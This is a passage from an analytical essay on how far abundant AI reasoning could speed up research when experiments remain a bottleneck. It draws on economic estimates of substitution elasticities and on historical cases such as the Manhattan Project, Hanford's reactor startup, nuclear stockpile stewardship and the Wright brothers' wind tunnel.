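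The row for r = −1 is the series formula again. A project takes a/L + (1 − a)/K units of time, and its pace is one divided by that time. Anyone who models research as steps in series therefore assumes an elasticity of one half.

### Estimates from AI research

The elasticity is convenient to measure in AI research, because an experiment there usually means training a model, and the experiment's size is the computing power ("compute") it takes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

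If a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do, the elasticity of substitution between them can be estimated from how much more compute it buys per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute close substitutes, so a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

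To learn what works in their largest models, laboratories may need experiments of nearly that size. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it spent on training its main models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

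The two results differ because compute became much cheaper while training runs became much larger. The price of a unit of compute fell relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more compute, as they would if it were a substitute for researchers. But the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments, which took a growing share of the budget, as would happen if researchers couldn't do without them.

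Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the data for the second version, which counts near-frontier experiments, are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

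The first estimate is fragile too. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call the result qualitatively similar, but unlike 2.58, it is below 1, which implies a ceiling. With a = 0.5, that ceiling would be about 325 times today's pace, so it would matter only after an enormous increase in reasoning. There are too few observations to settle whether r is positive or negative. The observations also come from companies that hired more people, so they are weak evidence of what much better reasoners would do.

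### From small changes to very large ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an estimate from American manufacturing, where economists put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7 (r = −0.4). If AI research is similar, unlimited reasoning would speed it up less than sixfold. Other estimates for the economy put r between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and 100 times.

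Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives several reasons to distrust these ceilings. One is that the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two in the studies behind them, whereas the forecasts concern increases of a thousandfold or more.

The table supports him. Doubling the amount of reasoning raises the pace to 1.38 at r = −0.4 and to 1.41 at r = 0, so an economist who had seen only doublings would have to measure progress to within about 2% to distinguish a ceiling of six from no ceiling. But research could also behave like r = 0 over the range anyone has observed and still have a ceiling, because it includes a step that nothing can shorten, such as a year of waiting to see whether a treatment works. Data on small changes would not reveal that ceiling.

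Davidson also points out that studies over longer periods find higher elasticities, and that r = 0 fits long-run growth well. This may be because firms can't use a sudden influx of workers properly at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. He thinks fast AI systems might complete that adjustment in days or weeks. But the long-run record is weaker support than it seems, because firms were also buying more machines throughout, so it doesn't show what happens when one input grows a thousandfold and the other stays fixed.

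Another objection is that the studies count workers without accounting for their skill. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one. The median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, r can't be −0.4, because at that value even unlimited reasoning gives less than a sixfold speedup. But eight guesses are weak evidence. Also, if a better researcher is just equivalent to several ordinary ones, the ceiling doesn't change. Better researchers raise it only by learning more from each experiment, which has the same effect as a larger K.

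In AI research, the number of experiments can also grow without new hardware, since a more efficient algorithm lets the same computers run more of them. Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He offers this as a reply to the objection that only near-frontier experiments count, and it is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. Researchers presumably learned to draw conclusions from smaller runs, which is a way of replacing experiments with thought. The evidence is less relevant to fields such as medicine, where experiments are slow.

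The remaining arguments are weaker. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible after talking to AI researchers about how they could use abundant thinking to design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop them early. But this is a direct guess at the ceiling, which was supposed to be derived from the elasticity, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low one. He adds that there may be several routes to better AI and that only one has to avoid large experiments, which helps his case only if such a route exists.

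Davidson guesses that r lies between −0.2 and 0. With ten times as much reasoning, the two ends of that range imply similar speedups, 2.8 times and 3.2 times. With 100,000 times as much, they imply speedups of 20 times and 316 times. Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute would probably not stop AI systems from accelerating AI research at first, but might well stop them later.

### Research as search

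The production function treats reasoning as a quantity without specifying what reasoning does. In models of search, a researcher looks through many candidates for a good one, and reasoning helps decide which to try.

Candidate ideas are rarely scarce, because most new ideas combine old ones. The economist Paul Romer gave the example of a child's chemistry set. A set with N jars allows 2^N − 1 mixtures, not counting differences in amounts. Twenty jars allow more than a million mixtures, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰.

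Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998) models new ideas as combinations of existing ones. If any two ideas can be combined into a candidate for a new one, 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas give 499,500. The number of candidates soon exceeds anyone's capacity to follow them up. Growth then depends on processing, which means turning a candidate into an idea that works. In the model, idea generation therefore soon stops being the bottleneck. But processing includes choosing which candidates to test as well as testing them, and better reasoning helps with the choice.

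Suppose nobody knows a candidate's quality before testing it, and that qualities follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Most candidates are poor, and each extra point of quality makes them about 2.7 times as rare. If a laboratory tests n candidates at random, the expected quality of the best is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. That is about 5.2 for 100 tests and 7.5 for 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 tests therefore adds 2.3 points, and adding another 2.3 takes 9,000 more tests.

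If a reasoner can discard the worst 900 of 1,000 candidates without error, the best candidate is among the remaining 100. The laboratory will then find it with 100 tests and again reach 7.5, the same gain as from running ten times as many tests without selection.

Selection errors shrink the gain. If only 50 of the 100 selected candidates belong to the best tenth, the expected best falls to about 6.8, the same as if the laboratory had tested 500 at random. If only 20 do, it falls to 5.9, the same as from about 200 random tests. If only ten do, the selection is no better than chance. Drug researchers face this problem when they rely on cheap early tests, whose accuracy they call predictive validity.

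These figures assume that the errors are random. A consistent prejudice, like Haber and Mittasch's preference for pure substances, can do more harm. If a reasoner always rejects the best thousandth of candidates, the laboratory will never find anything better than 6.9, however many tests it runs.

The gain from more tests also depends on how common outstanding candidates are. If quality follows a bell curve, going from 100 tests to 1,000 raises the expected best only from 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, the gain is much larger than in the exponential case. A similar model of search is one explanation for learning curves, the regular fall in a product's unit cost as cumulative output grows.

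Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, built selection into a model of a whole research project. A team first needs a question, then an idea that narrows down where to look, then a specific design, and finally a test. The number of successes per scientist is the product of four numbers:

P(question) × P(idea) × P(a test succeeds) × tests per scientist

Their example is a search for a molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If one molecule in a million works, a random test has a one-in-a-million chance of success. An AI model that raised the rate to one in a thousand would make each test a thousand times as productive.

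Because the four numbers multiply, doubling any of them doubles the output, but the first three are probabilities and can't exceed 1. A perfect reasoner would always have a question and an idea and would always choose the right design, so every test would succeed and only more tests could increase the output. How much better selection can help therefore depends on how often tests already succeed. If one in a million succeeds, it can increase the number of successes up to a million times, but if one in three does, it can at most triple them.

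Agrawal and colleagues also report three conditions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given for AI to be useful in choosing designs. There must be too many possibilities to try them all, a clear goal, and plenty of data, real or simulated. In 1909 BASF had an enormous number of possible catalysts and a clear goal, but hardly any data on mixtures. It may have needed several thousand tests before even an excellent reasoner could have predicted the results of the rest.

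### Forecasts of the overall speed-up

The most ambitious forecast comes from two philosophers at Forethought. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI systems able to do the thinking of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. In their model the growth rate of technology is

g = c × S^0.75 × T^(−2.4)

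where S is total research effort, T the level of technology and c a constant. The power 0.75 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The power −2.4 means that further progress takes more effort as technology advances. With these values, which they take from earlier work on research productivity, effort that grows by 4% a year keeps technology growing at 1.25% a year.

To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first increase by a factor of 21.5, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then rise by 40% a year, or another 29-fold over ten years, to offset the growing difficulty of research, for a total increase of about 600-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort increases ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

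They then account for experiments in a footnote, combining thinking and physical inputs with r = 0 and giving thinking a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of research spending. This raises the thinking required roughly tenfold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase in all, which is still far less than ten million.

However, at r = 0 there is no ceiling. If r is negative and physical inputs stay fixed, research effort can't rise above F = 0.3^(1/r) times its starting level. Even with unlimited reasoning from the first day, ten years would then bring no more than

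ln(1 + 0.03 × 10 × F^0.75) / 0.03

years of ordinary progress, where 0.03 is 2.4 times the usual growth rate of 1.25%. That comes to about 112 years at r = −0.2, 45 years at r = −0.4 and 18 years at r = −1. The forecast of a century just survives at the lower end of Davidson's range but fails at the value for manufacturing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that physical inputs won't stay fixed. If experiments were holding back a huge supply of thinking, people would build more laboratories, move workers into them and later add robots. They also tested a model in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase makes growth about 13 times as fast, but only if discoveries don't get harder to make. They concede that the case is no longer clear if discoveries do get harder.

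Their other defence is that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computing could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. Economists who study "weak links" doubt that this would make people much richer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential and the elasticity between tasks is only 0.3. If a share s of the economy became infinitely productive, total output would rise by a factor of

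(1/(1 − s))^(e/(1 − e))

where e is the elasticity. This is the same ceiling as before, with s in place of a. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of one half and by less than 1% at 0.3. For all the work that people could do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, the gains are 50% and a little under 20%.

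These gains are in output, however. A century of progress in mathematics could be real and still add little to what an economy produces.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when machines gradually take over more tasks, including research tasks. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so this result means only that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

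Both simulations use the elasticity of 0.3 for production and assume, without measuring it, that the same value applies to research. They also rely on an uncertain history of automation, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

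According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Computers invert matrices quickly, for instance, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to their views about weak links.

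The speed of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because it predicts that automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. Progress could therefore be rapid even if reasoning alone has a limited effect, provided that machines soon run the experiments too.

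Agrawal and colleagues are more cautious. They would call a doubling of long-run growth, from 2% to 4% a year, transformational. They assume that human judgement will remain necessary in science for about ten years, so their model can't be evidence that it will. They also quote economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55% in total over ten years. Acemoglu left out any effect of AI on the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within the decade. His estimate therefore has little bearing on how much research would speed up with better reasoning.

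Thorstad argues that nobody has given strong enough evidence for an explosion in machine intelligence. Besides bottlenecks, he points to physical limits such as energy and the size of atoms, and to the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find. He also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The search model gives the same pattern, since each tenfold increase in tests adds 2.3 points.

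How small such gains look, though, depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people, and his arguments don't rule out a smaller acceleration. Even in his own example, the algorithm can become almost ten times as fast, and technology advancing at ten times its usual pace would make a century of progress in a decade.

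## Nuclear weapons projects and their tests

A reasoner who always picked the right design would need only one test, to confirm the choice. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, came close to this. On 16 July 1945 its scientists successfully exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, which also worked, although nobody had set off a complete bomb of that design before.

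Nuclear weapons projects are the best-known case of engineers getting a new device right with hardly any full-system tests. People still disagree about how much of the success came from theory and how much from money, factories and partial tests.

### A quick idea and a slow project

The central idea behind the atomic bomb came quickly once physicists knew that uranium nuclei could split. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but knew of no element that would sustain one. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. When the news became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw within about a week that fission might make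 a chain reaction possible. By the end of April the *New York Times* had published an article on the prospect of huge explosions.

Fission itself took longer to recognise. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, but they thought they were making new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that year without proof, and her paper had little influence. So for about four years hardly anyone drew the right conclusion from the existing evidence, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that scientists under-use their data. It also took careful chemistry to show that Noddack was right.

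The first working bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. By Ord's count, the American programme had about half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. It spent $15 million before the major commitment began and $1.8 billion afterwards. A shortage of ideas doesn't explain the slow middle years. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, received a British report that a bomb was feasible and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

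Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan had programmes too, and Ord calls this something of a natural experiment. German physicists worked out in July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, they ran a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it used up. But they never argued for a large programme, even though Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

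That looks like a failure to commit resources, but Germany had other disadvantages too. Half the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated. Those who stayed mismeasured graphite's properties and rejected it as a reactor material, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies kept sabotaging. British physicists made the same mistake, but the Americans corrected them. With so many differences, the comparison can't show which one mattered most.

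The whole American programme cost $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of one year's national income, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. The plants at Oak Ridge, which separated the type of uranium needed for a bomb, took 60% of the budget. Hanford, which made plutonium, took 20%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%, and other research and development took another 4%. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* criticises popular accounts for celebrating the physicists at the expense of the engineers and of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

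Ord warns against inferring the bottleneck from these percentages. He distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. Scientists cost little to hire, but there were few of them, and no country could have found many more elite physicists before the war ended. Doubling the budget would have paid for twice as many construction workers, but not for another physicist as good as Fermi.

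A better idea might also have saved much of the money spent on separating uranium, the largest expense. Separation was so costly that the Americans funded several methods at once, including the centrifuge, which teams in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped after practical problems. Small teams got it to work after the war. According to Ord, their changes were relatively minor, used existing engineering techniques, and made centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. He blames the wartime teams for settling on one basic design too early and then only adjusting it.

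If he is right, much of Oak Ridge was a very expensive substitute for an idea that nobody had in time. Managers with a deadline could not know that the centrifuge was a few changes away from working, so it made sense for them to pay for methods that already worked.

### The partial tests behind Trinity

Physicists understood the theory of the bomb in outline when Los Alamos opened in 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. Even so, the first explosion came 28 months after the first scientists arrived.

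The theorists themselves had underestimated the remaining work. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group of them at Berkeley to consider how a bomb might work. *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, a history of early weapons calculations, recounts that after two days they thought they had nearly solved the problem, and they moved on to a more powerful weapon. By the end of the meeting, they had concluded that even the first bomb would take a major scientific and technical effort.

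The uranium bomb turned out to be fairly close to what the scientists had imagined. Ord rates its design as easy compared with the other parts of the programme, and the scientists trusted it. Fuel was harder to get. By August 1945 Oak Ridge had produced enough for one bomb, and shortly after the war officials expected to make only about six a year. The scientists relied on theory and partial tests because the design was simple and a full test would have used up the only uranium bomb in existence, which would have taken about two months to replace at that rate.

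Plutonium was cheaper to produce than uranium-235 but much harder to use. Los Alamos had hoped to put it in a bomb of the same simple design, but learned that plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that would make such a bomb fizzle and was impractical to remove. The laboratory had to turn to the far more difficult implosion design. Ord adds that it may have been lucky that nobody foresaw the problem sooner, since the managers might have abandoned plutonium altogether, even though it worked out very well in the end.

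Work on implosion began with almost no knowledge of the process, according to Gillier and Lenfle's *Experimenting in the Unknown*, which also mentions a crisis of scientific instruments. *Critical assembly*, a technical history of Los Alamos, describes trial and error under wartime deadlines. The management scholars Lenfle and Loch, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), say the Manhattan Project combined trial and error with parallel trials of different approaches. They add that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear this in seminars.

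The physicist and software developer John McGowan describes two kinds of partial test at Los Alamos in a 2013 article on Math Blog. Scientists fired trial assemblies without nuclear fuel to see whether the explosives behaved as they should. They also brought nuclear material close to a runaway chain reaction and compared the measurements with their calculations, which let them check nearly all of the theory of the chain reaction without an explosion. The experiments with nuclear material killed at least two people.

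McGowan gives no count of these tests. In an earlier article on Math Blog (2011), he estimates that a typical mechanical invention takes thousands of component trials and hundreds of partial or complete trials of the full system. The implosion bomb had only one full trial before its use in war, but its component testing looks much closer to typical.

McGowan suspects that Los Alamos ran so many explosive trials because its calculations weren't accurate enough. A reader of the 2013 article disagreed, arguing that the early implosion experiments were useless and that the project succeeded only after the mathematician John von Neumann arrived and worked out what the experimenters couldn't. Ord's account is compatible with both views. He thinks the implosion bomb would probably not have been ready in time without von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who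 led the essential development work.

### The shutdown at Hanford

The first plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, had to work at full scale with little prior testing. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* gives the reactor's design power as more than a million times that of Fermi's first reactor in Chicago. A pilot plant at Oak Ridge had run since November 1943, but it used air for cooling, while the Hanford reactor used water.

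Operators started the reactor around midnight on 26 September 1944. It reached the power they wanted, then began to lose it, and had stopped by the next evening. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, people who were there describe the search for the cause. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, the company that built the reactor, plotted the decline and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler worked out that the reactor was producing a form of xenon that absorbed the neutrons it needed. Fermi then calculated that more fuel would overcome the effect.

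The reactor had room for more fuel because DuPont had insisted on it. Fermi had reportedly said that 1,500 fuel tubes were enough, but George Graves, a DuPont engineer, wanted a reserve. Greenewalt took the request to Groves, and the company added about 500 tubes. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious.

The reserve was only just large enough. The reactor had 2,004 tubes, and according to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, its output steadied with about 1,950 in use. That is 30% more than Fermi's figure, so a 25% reserve would have been too small. Operators removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day, and plutonium from Hanford reached Los Alamos on 2 February 1945, five months before Trinity.

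Wheeler had warned that xenon or a similar element might poison the reaction, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist who watched the startup, recalled that the Oak Ridge reactor had shown signs of misbehaving that might have pointed to this, though nobody could prove it. A better reasoner might have taken the hint more seriously, but would have found it hard to say whether 100 extra tubes were needed or 1,000, because the reactors had not yet run at a power where the effect was plain.

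Because DuPont had paid for a third more tubes, it didn't have to know the answer. Spare capacity like this helps only with faults that can be fixed by adding more of the same thing. Thicker steel would not have saved BASF's first ammonia reactors, because hydrogen would have attacked the extra metal too.

### What calculation could and could not settle

Teller distracted the Berkeley group by proposing a hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion. *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First* reports that the physicists found several difficulties in the theory of the hydrogen bomb. They put the fission bomb first, partly because the hydrogen bomb would need one to start it.

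Teller kept working on his design through the 1940s. In 1950 two mathematicians at Los Alamos, Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, worked through the opening stages by hand and found that the design would need far more of a rare ingredient than Teller had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that the reaction would probably die out anyway, and a simulation on one of the first electronic computers supported these results. Los Alamos never built a full-scale version, so the calculations saved a test and the reactor time needed to make the ingredient. In 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, which succeeded in a full-scale test the next year.

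Designers can reject a design by calculation more easily than they can approve one, because a single unfixable fault is enough to reject it, while approving it safely requires them to have thought of everything that matters. But a rejection applies only to the designs examined. In 1940 Soviet physicists calculated that a reactor would not run on natural uranium, and they were right about the only fuel arrangement they had considered. After spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were building such reactors, the Soviet physicists tried other arrangements and found a suitable one almost at once.

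Another calculation from the 1942 meeting had to be right because the scientists could not risk a test. Teller had noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that this could not happen, and that it had seemed possible only because he had used very cautious assumptions. Ord credits the group for checking but is less happy with the conditions in which they did so, because secrecy prevented outside review and the scientists wanted to find that the bomb was safe to test.

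His worry comes from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Ord writes that the predicted yield was 5 megatons, equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT, and that the actual yield was three times that. Other accounts put the prediction at 6 megatons, which makes the actual 15 megatons two and a half times the prediction. The designers had assumed that one component of the fuel would contribute nothing, but it reacted and released more energy than the component they were relying on. The explosion spread radioactive contamination over a much larger area than anyone had planned for.

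Los Alamos had spent much longer on this prediction than on the question of the atmosphere, and by 1954 it knew far more about fusion. The arithmetic was right, but the designers had left out a reaction, just as Lee's imaginary programmer left the sloshing fuel out of the simulated rocket. A small laboratory experiment could probably have revealed the reaction if anyone had thought it worth doing, so better reasoning might have helped, mainly by suggesting what to measure. Instead, the designers learned of the reaction from the full test, and later American weapons used the supposedly inert material on purpose.

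### Weapons work without full tests

Countries kept testing nuclear weapons after the first bombs worked. Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security* reports that they carried out about 2,000 tests before 1997, more than half of them American. The tests were largely meant to advance weapons science, validate new designs and make sure that existing weapons were reliable. The people who knew the theory best evidently still thought it was worth checking by experiment, although laboratories also had budgets and careers that depended on tests.

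The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began studying the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1987, describes how the laboratories' position on testing changed. In the late 1980s they insisted that they couldn't vouch for ageing weapons without testing them. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, made their directors debate this with three physicists who favoured a test ban. On the second afternoon, one director said that the laboratories could manage without tests if they received the same resources as before.

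Stockpile Stewardship, the US programme that replaced nuclear testing, started at $4.5 billion a year and had grown to over $8 billion by about 2015. It paid for some of the world's fastest computers, but also for underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and a great deal of equipment for partial tests, including the world's most powerful laser. Replacing the full test took more reasoning and more experiments, and it doesn't seem to have saved money.

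The laboratories also had an easier problem than the designers of 1943. *Without Testing* (Martz, 2014) explains that their job had changed from designing new weapons to maintaining existing ones. The designs had passed full tests, so the scientists could compare their simulations with the old results. They mostly had to predict how a few decades of ageing would affect weapons built to those designs.

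How far the test record applies to today's weapons is disputed. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* argues that the basis for trusting the weapons is weakening, because ageing, repairs and deliberate modifications mean they now differ from the ones that were tested. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had argued for ending tests, wanted to replace old weapons with identical copies so that the test results would still apply. The laboratories chose instead to let the weapons change gradually and to rely on expert judgement about the changes.

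That judgement depends heavily on computer programs. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people use technology, interviewed weapons designers for the book on which The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* is based. One explained that you can verify that a program solves its equations correctly, but it is much harder to show that they are the right equations. Older designers had written their own programs, and worried that younger colleagues were borrowing code they didn't fully understand. One retired designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgement is excellent.

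The laser at Livermore provided one public test of the simulation programs. Its former director had predicted that by late 2012 it would produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser put in. A government report that year said the shots were falling short of the simulated energies. The laboratory reached the goal in December 2022, ten years late. The simulations were right that the goal was possible, but they badly underestimated how much experimental work it would take.

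Gusterson argues more broadly that tests had also trained people. Young designers learned by predicting what a device would do, watching it explode and finding out how wrong the prediction was. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) went further, arguing that much of the knowledge needed to design a weapon is tacit. If the last experienced designers retire without successors, they argued, the weapons will in a limited sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wants them again will partly have to reinvent them. When the Livermore designer Seymour Sack was about to retire in 2005, his colleagues worried about how much he had never written down, which led to a push to videotape him and other departing scientists.

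The loss of tests may not be the only cause of the decline. Gusterson's *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005) argues that it started while testing was still going on, and that by the 1970s and 1980s the work had become routine and its achievements were shrinking. He thinks a field can decline because it has exhausted an approach as well as because somebody restricts it. CSIS's *Maintaining the Real Nuclear Deterrent* is more optimistic, arguing that simulation and laboratory work have in many ways taught scientists more about weapons physics than Cold War testing did.

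Both could be true, since understanding the physics and knowing how to design a working weapon are different skills. But nobody has exploded one of the altered weapons to check whether the confidence is justified. Without such a test, nothing could have revealed a failure, so more than thirty years without a known one is weak evidence that the weapons work.

### Was the first success a fluke?

In his 2011 article, McGowan calls the Manhattan Project a fluke and thinks planners should not use it as a model. Every breakthrough he has studied closely enough to tell took between hundreds and tens of thousands of trials, with the possible exception of some of Nikola Tesla's inventions. Besides the atomic bomb, he can name only a couple of complex machines that may have worked the first time. He did not choose his cases systematically, so we can't infer from his list how rare such successes are,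 but it is hard to think of many more.

He offers several explanations. The official history may have concealed failed tests, which he can't rule out but has no evidence for. It may also be easier to make something explode than to build an engine, which usually fails by exploding. Or the calculations may have worked unusually well.

By 2013 he had settled on the calculations as the main explanation. The first bombs had few parts and simple shapes, so physicists could solve the equations with desk calculators and punched-card machines. A rocket engine has tens of thousands of parts, including pumps and valves, and even modern supercomputers struggle to simulate one. Rocketry took more than forty years to get from the First World War to the first satellite, and many launches failed.

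This second explanation suggests that the bomb's success wasn't a fluke. If the bomb worked because its physics was calculable and partial tests could check almost all of it, other projects with those advantages should often succeed the first time too. Later bomb programmes fit this reasonably well. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded, though all four countries already knew that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union also had detailed information from spies. But calculable physics didn't guarantee success, since the first devices that Livermore tested, in 1953, fizzled.

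Money alone doesn't explain the Manhattan Project's success. McGowan points out that by 2013 the American "War on Cancer" had spent roughly ten times the project's budget, and he calls the results very disappointing. That is a little harsh, since cancer death rates have fallen since the early 1990s. But cancer researchers had money, talent and decades of experiments, and no equations to predict which treatment would work. The German physicists of 1942 had much of the theory but very little money. Los Alamos had enough of both, though the Hanford reactor still needed 450 more fuel tubes than Fermi had calculated.

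## Aircraft and spacecraft built with few test flights

Physicists could calculate how the first atomic bombs would behave because the shapes were simple. Aircraft and spacecraft are harder to calculate because air, burning fuel and vibration interact in ways that even good theory predicts poorly. One bad flight can kill the pilot or destroy the only spacecraft, so builders have tried to learn as much as possible before take-off.

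### The Wright brothers

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides when he lost control in August 1896 and fell to his death. Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker in Ohio, later pointed out that those glides totaled only about five hours in the air. He and his brother Orville decided that control was the main unsolved problem, and they worked on it for years before adding an engine. They often flew their gliders as kites, and when they rode them, they stayed low over soft sand.

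Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used the standard formula

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the wing's area, V the speed of the air, C a number for the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for air pressure. The accepted value of k, which dated from the eighteenth century, was 0.005, but the true value is about 0.0033. That error made the forecast 1.5 times too high, which leaves another factor of two to explain. Much of it came from C. The brothers had taken C from Lilienthal's table, which was roughly right for the wing he had measured but not for their stubbier one.

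In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. They tried up to 200 miniature wings in it and measured nearly 50 in detail. Their balance compared each wing's lift with the force of the same wind on flat plates, so the air-pressure coefficient k cancelled out. They could cut and bend a new metal wing in minutes, while a new glider took weeks. They also used the data to design propellers, treating each blade as a wing that moves in a circle. By their account, they designed the first pair entirely by calculation, and it turned two thirds of the engine's power into useful work.

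The Wright brothers' 1902 glider produced the lift they expected, and they made between 700 and 1,000 glides in it that autumn. When the glider banked, it sometimes slid towards its lower wing and spun into the sand. The wind tunnel could not have shown this fault, because the model wings in it never turned. The brothers corrected the fault by making the fixed tail movable. In December 1903 they made their first four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. They needed about 150 more flights over the next two years to develop an aeroplane that could turn and stay up at will.

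Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, regards the Wright brothers' work as invention by trial and error, arguing that no theory was good enough to guide them, so they had to build and fly. A commenter on his essay calls that technically true but misleading, because an aeroplane that nobody could control was too dangerous to test. The brothers therefore had to solve most of the problem without an aeroplane, by flying kites, watching birds, using a wind tunnel and testing parts separately.

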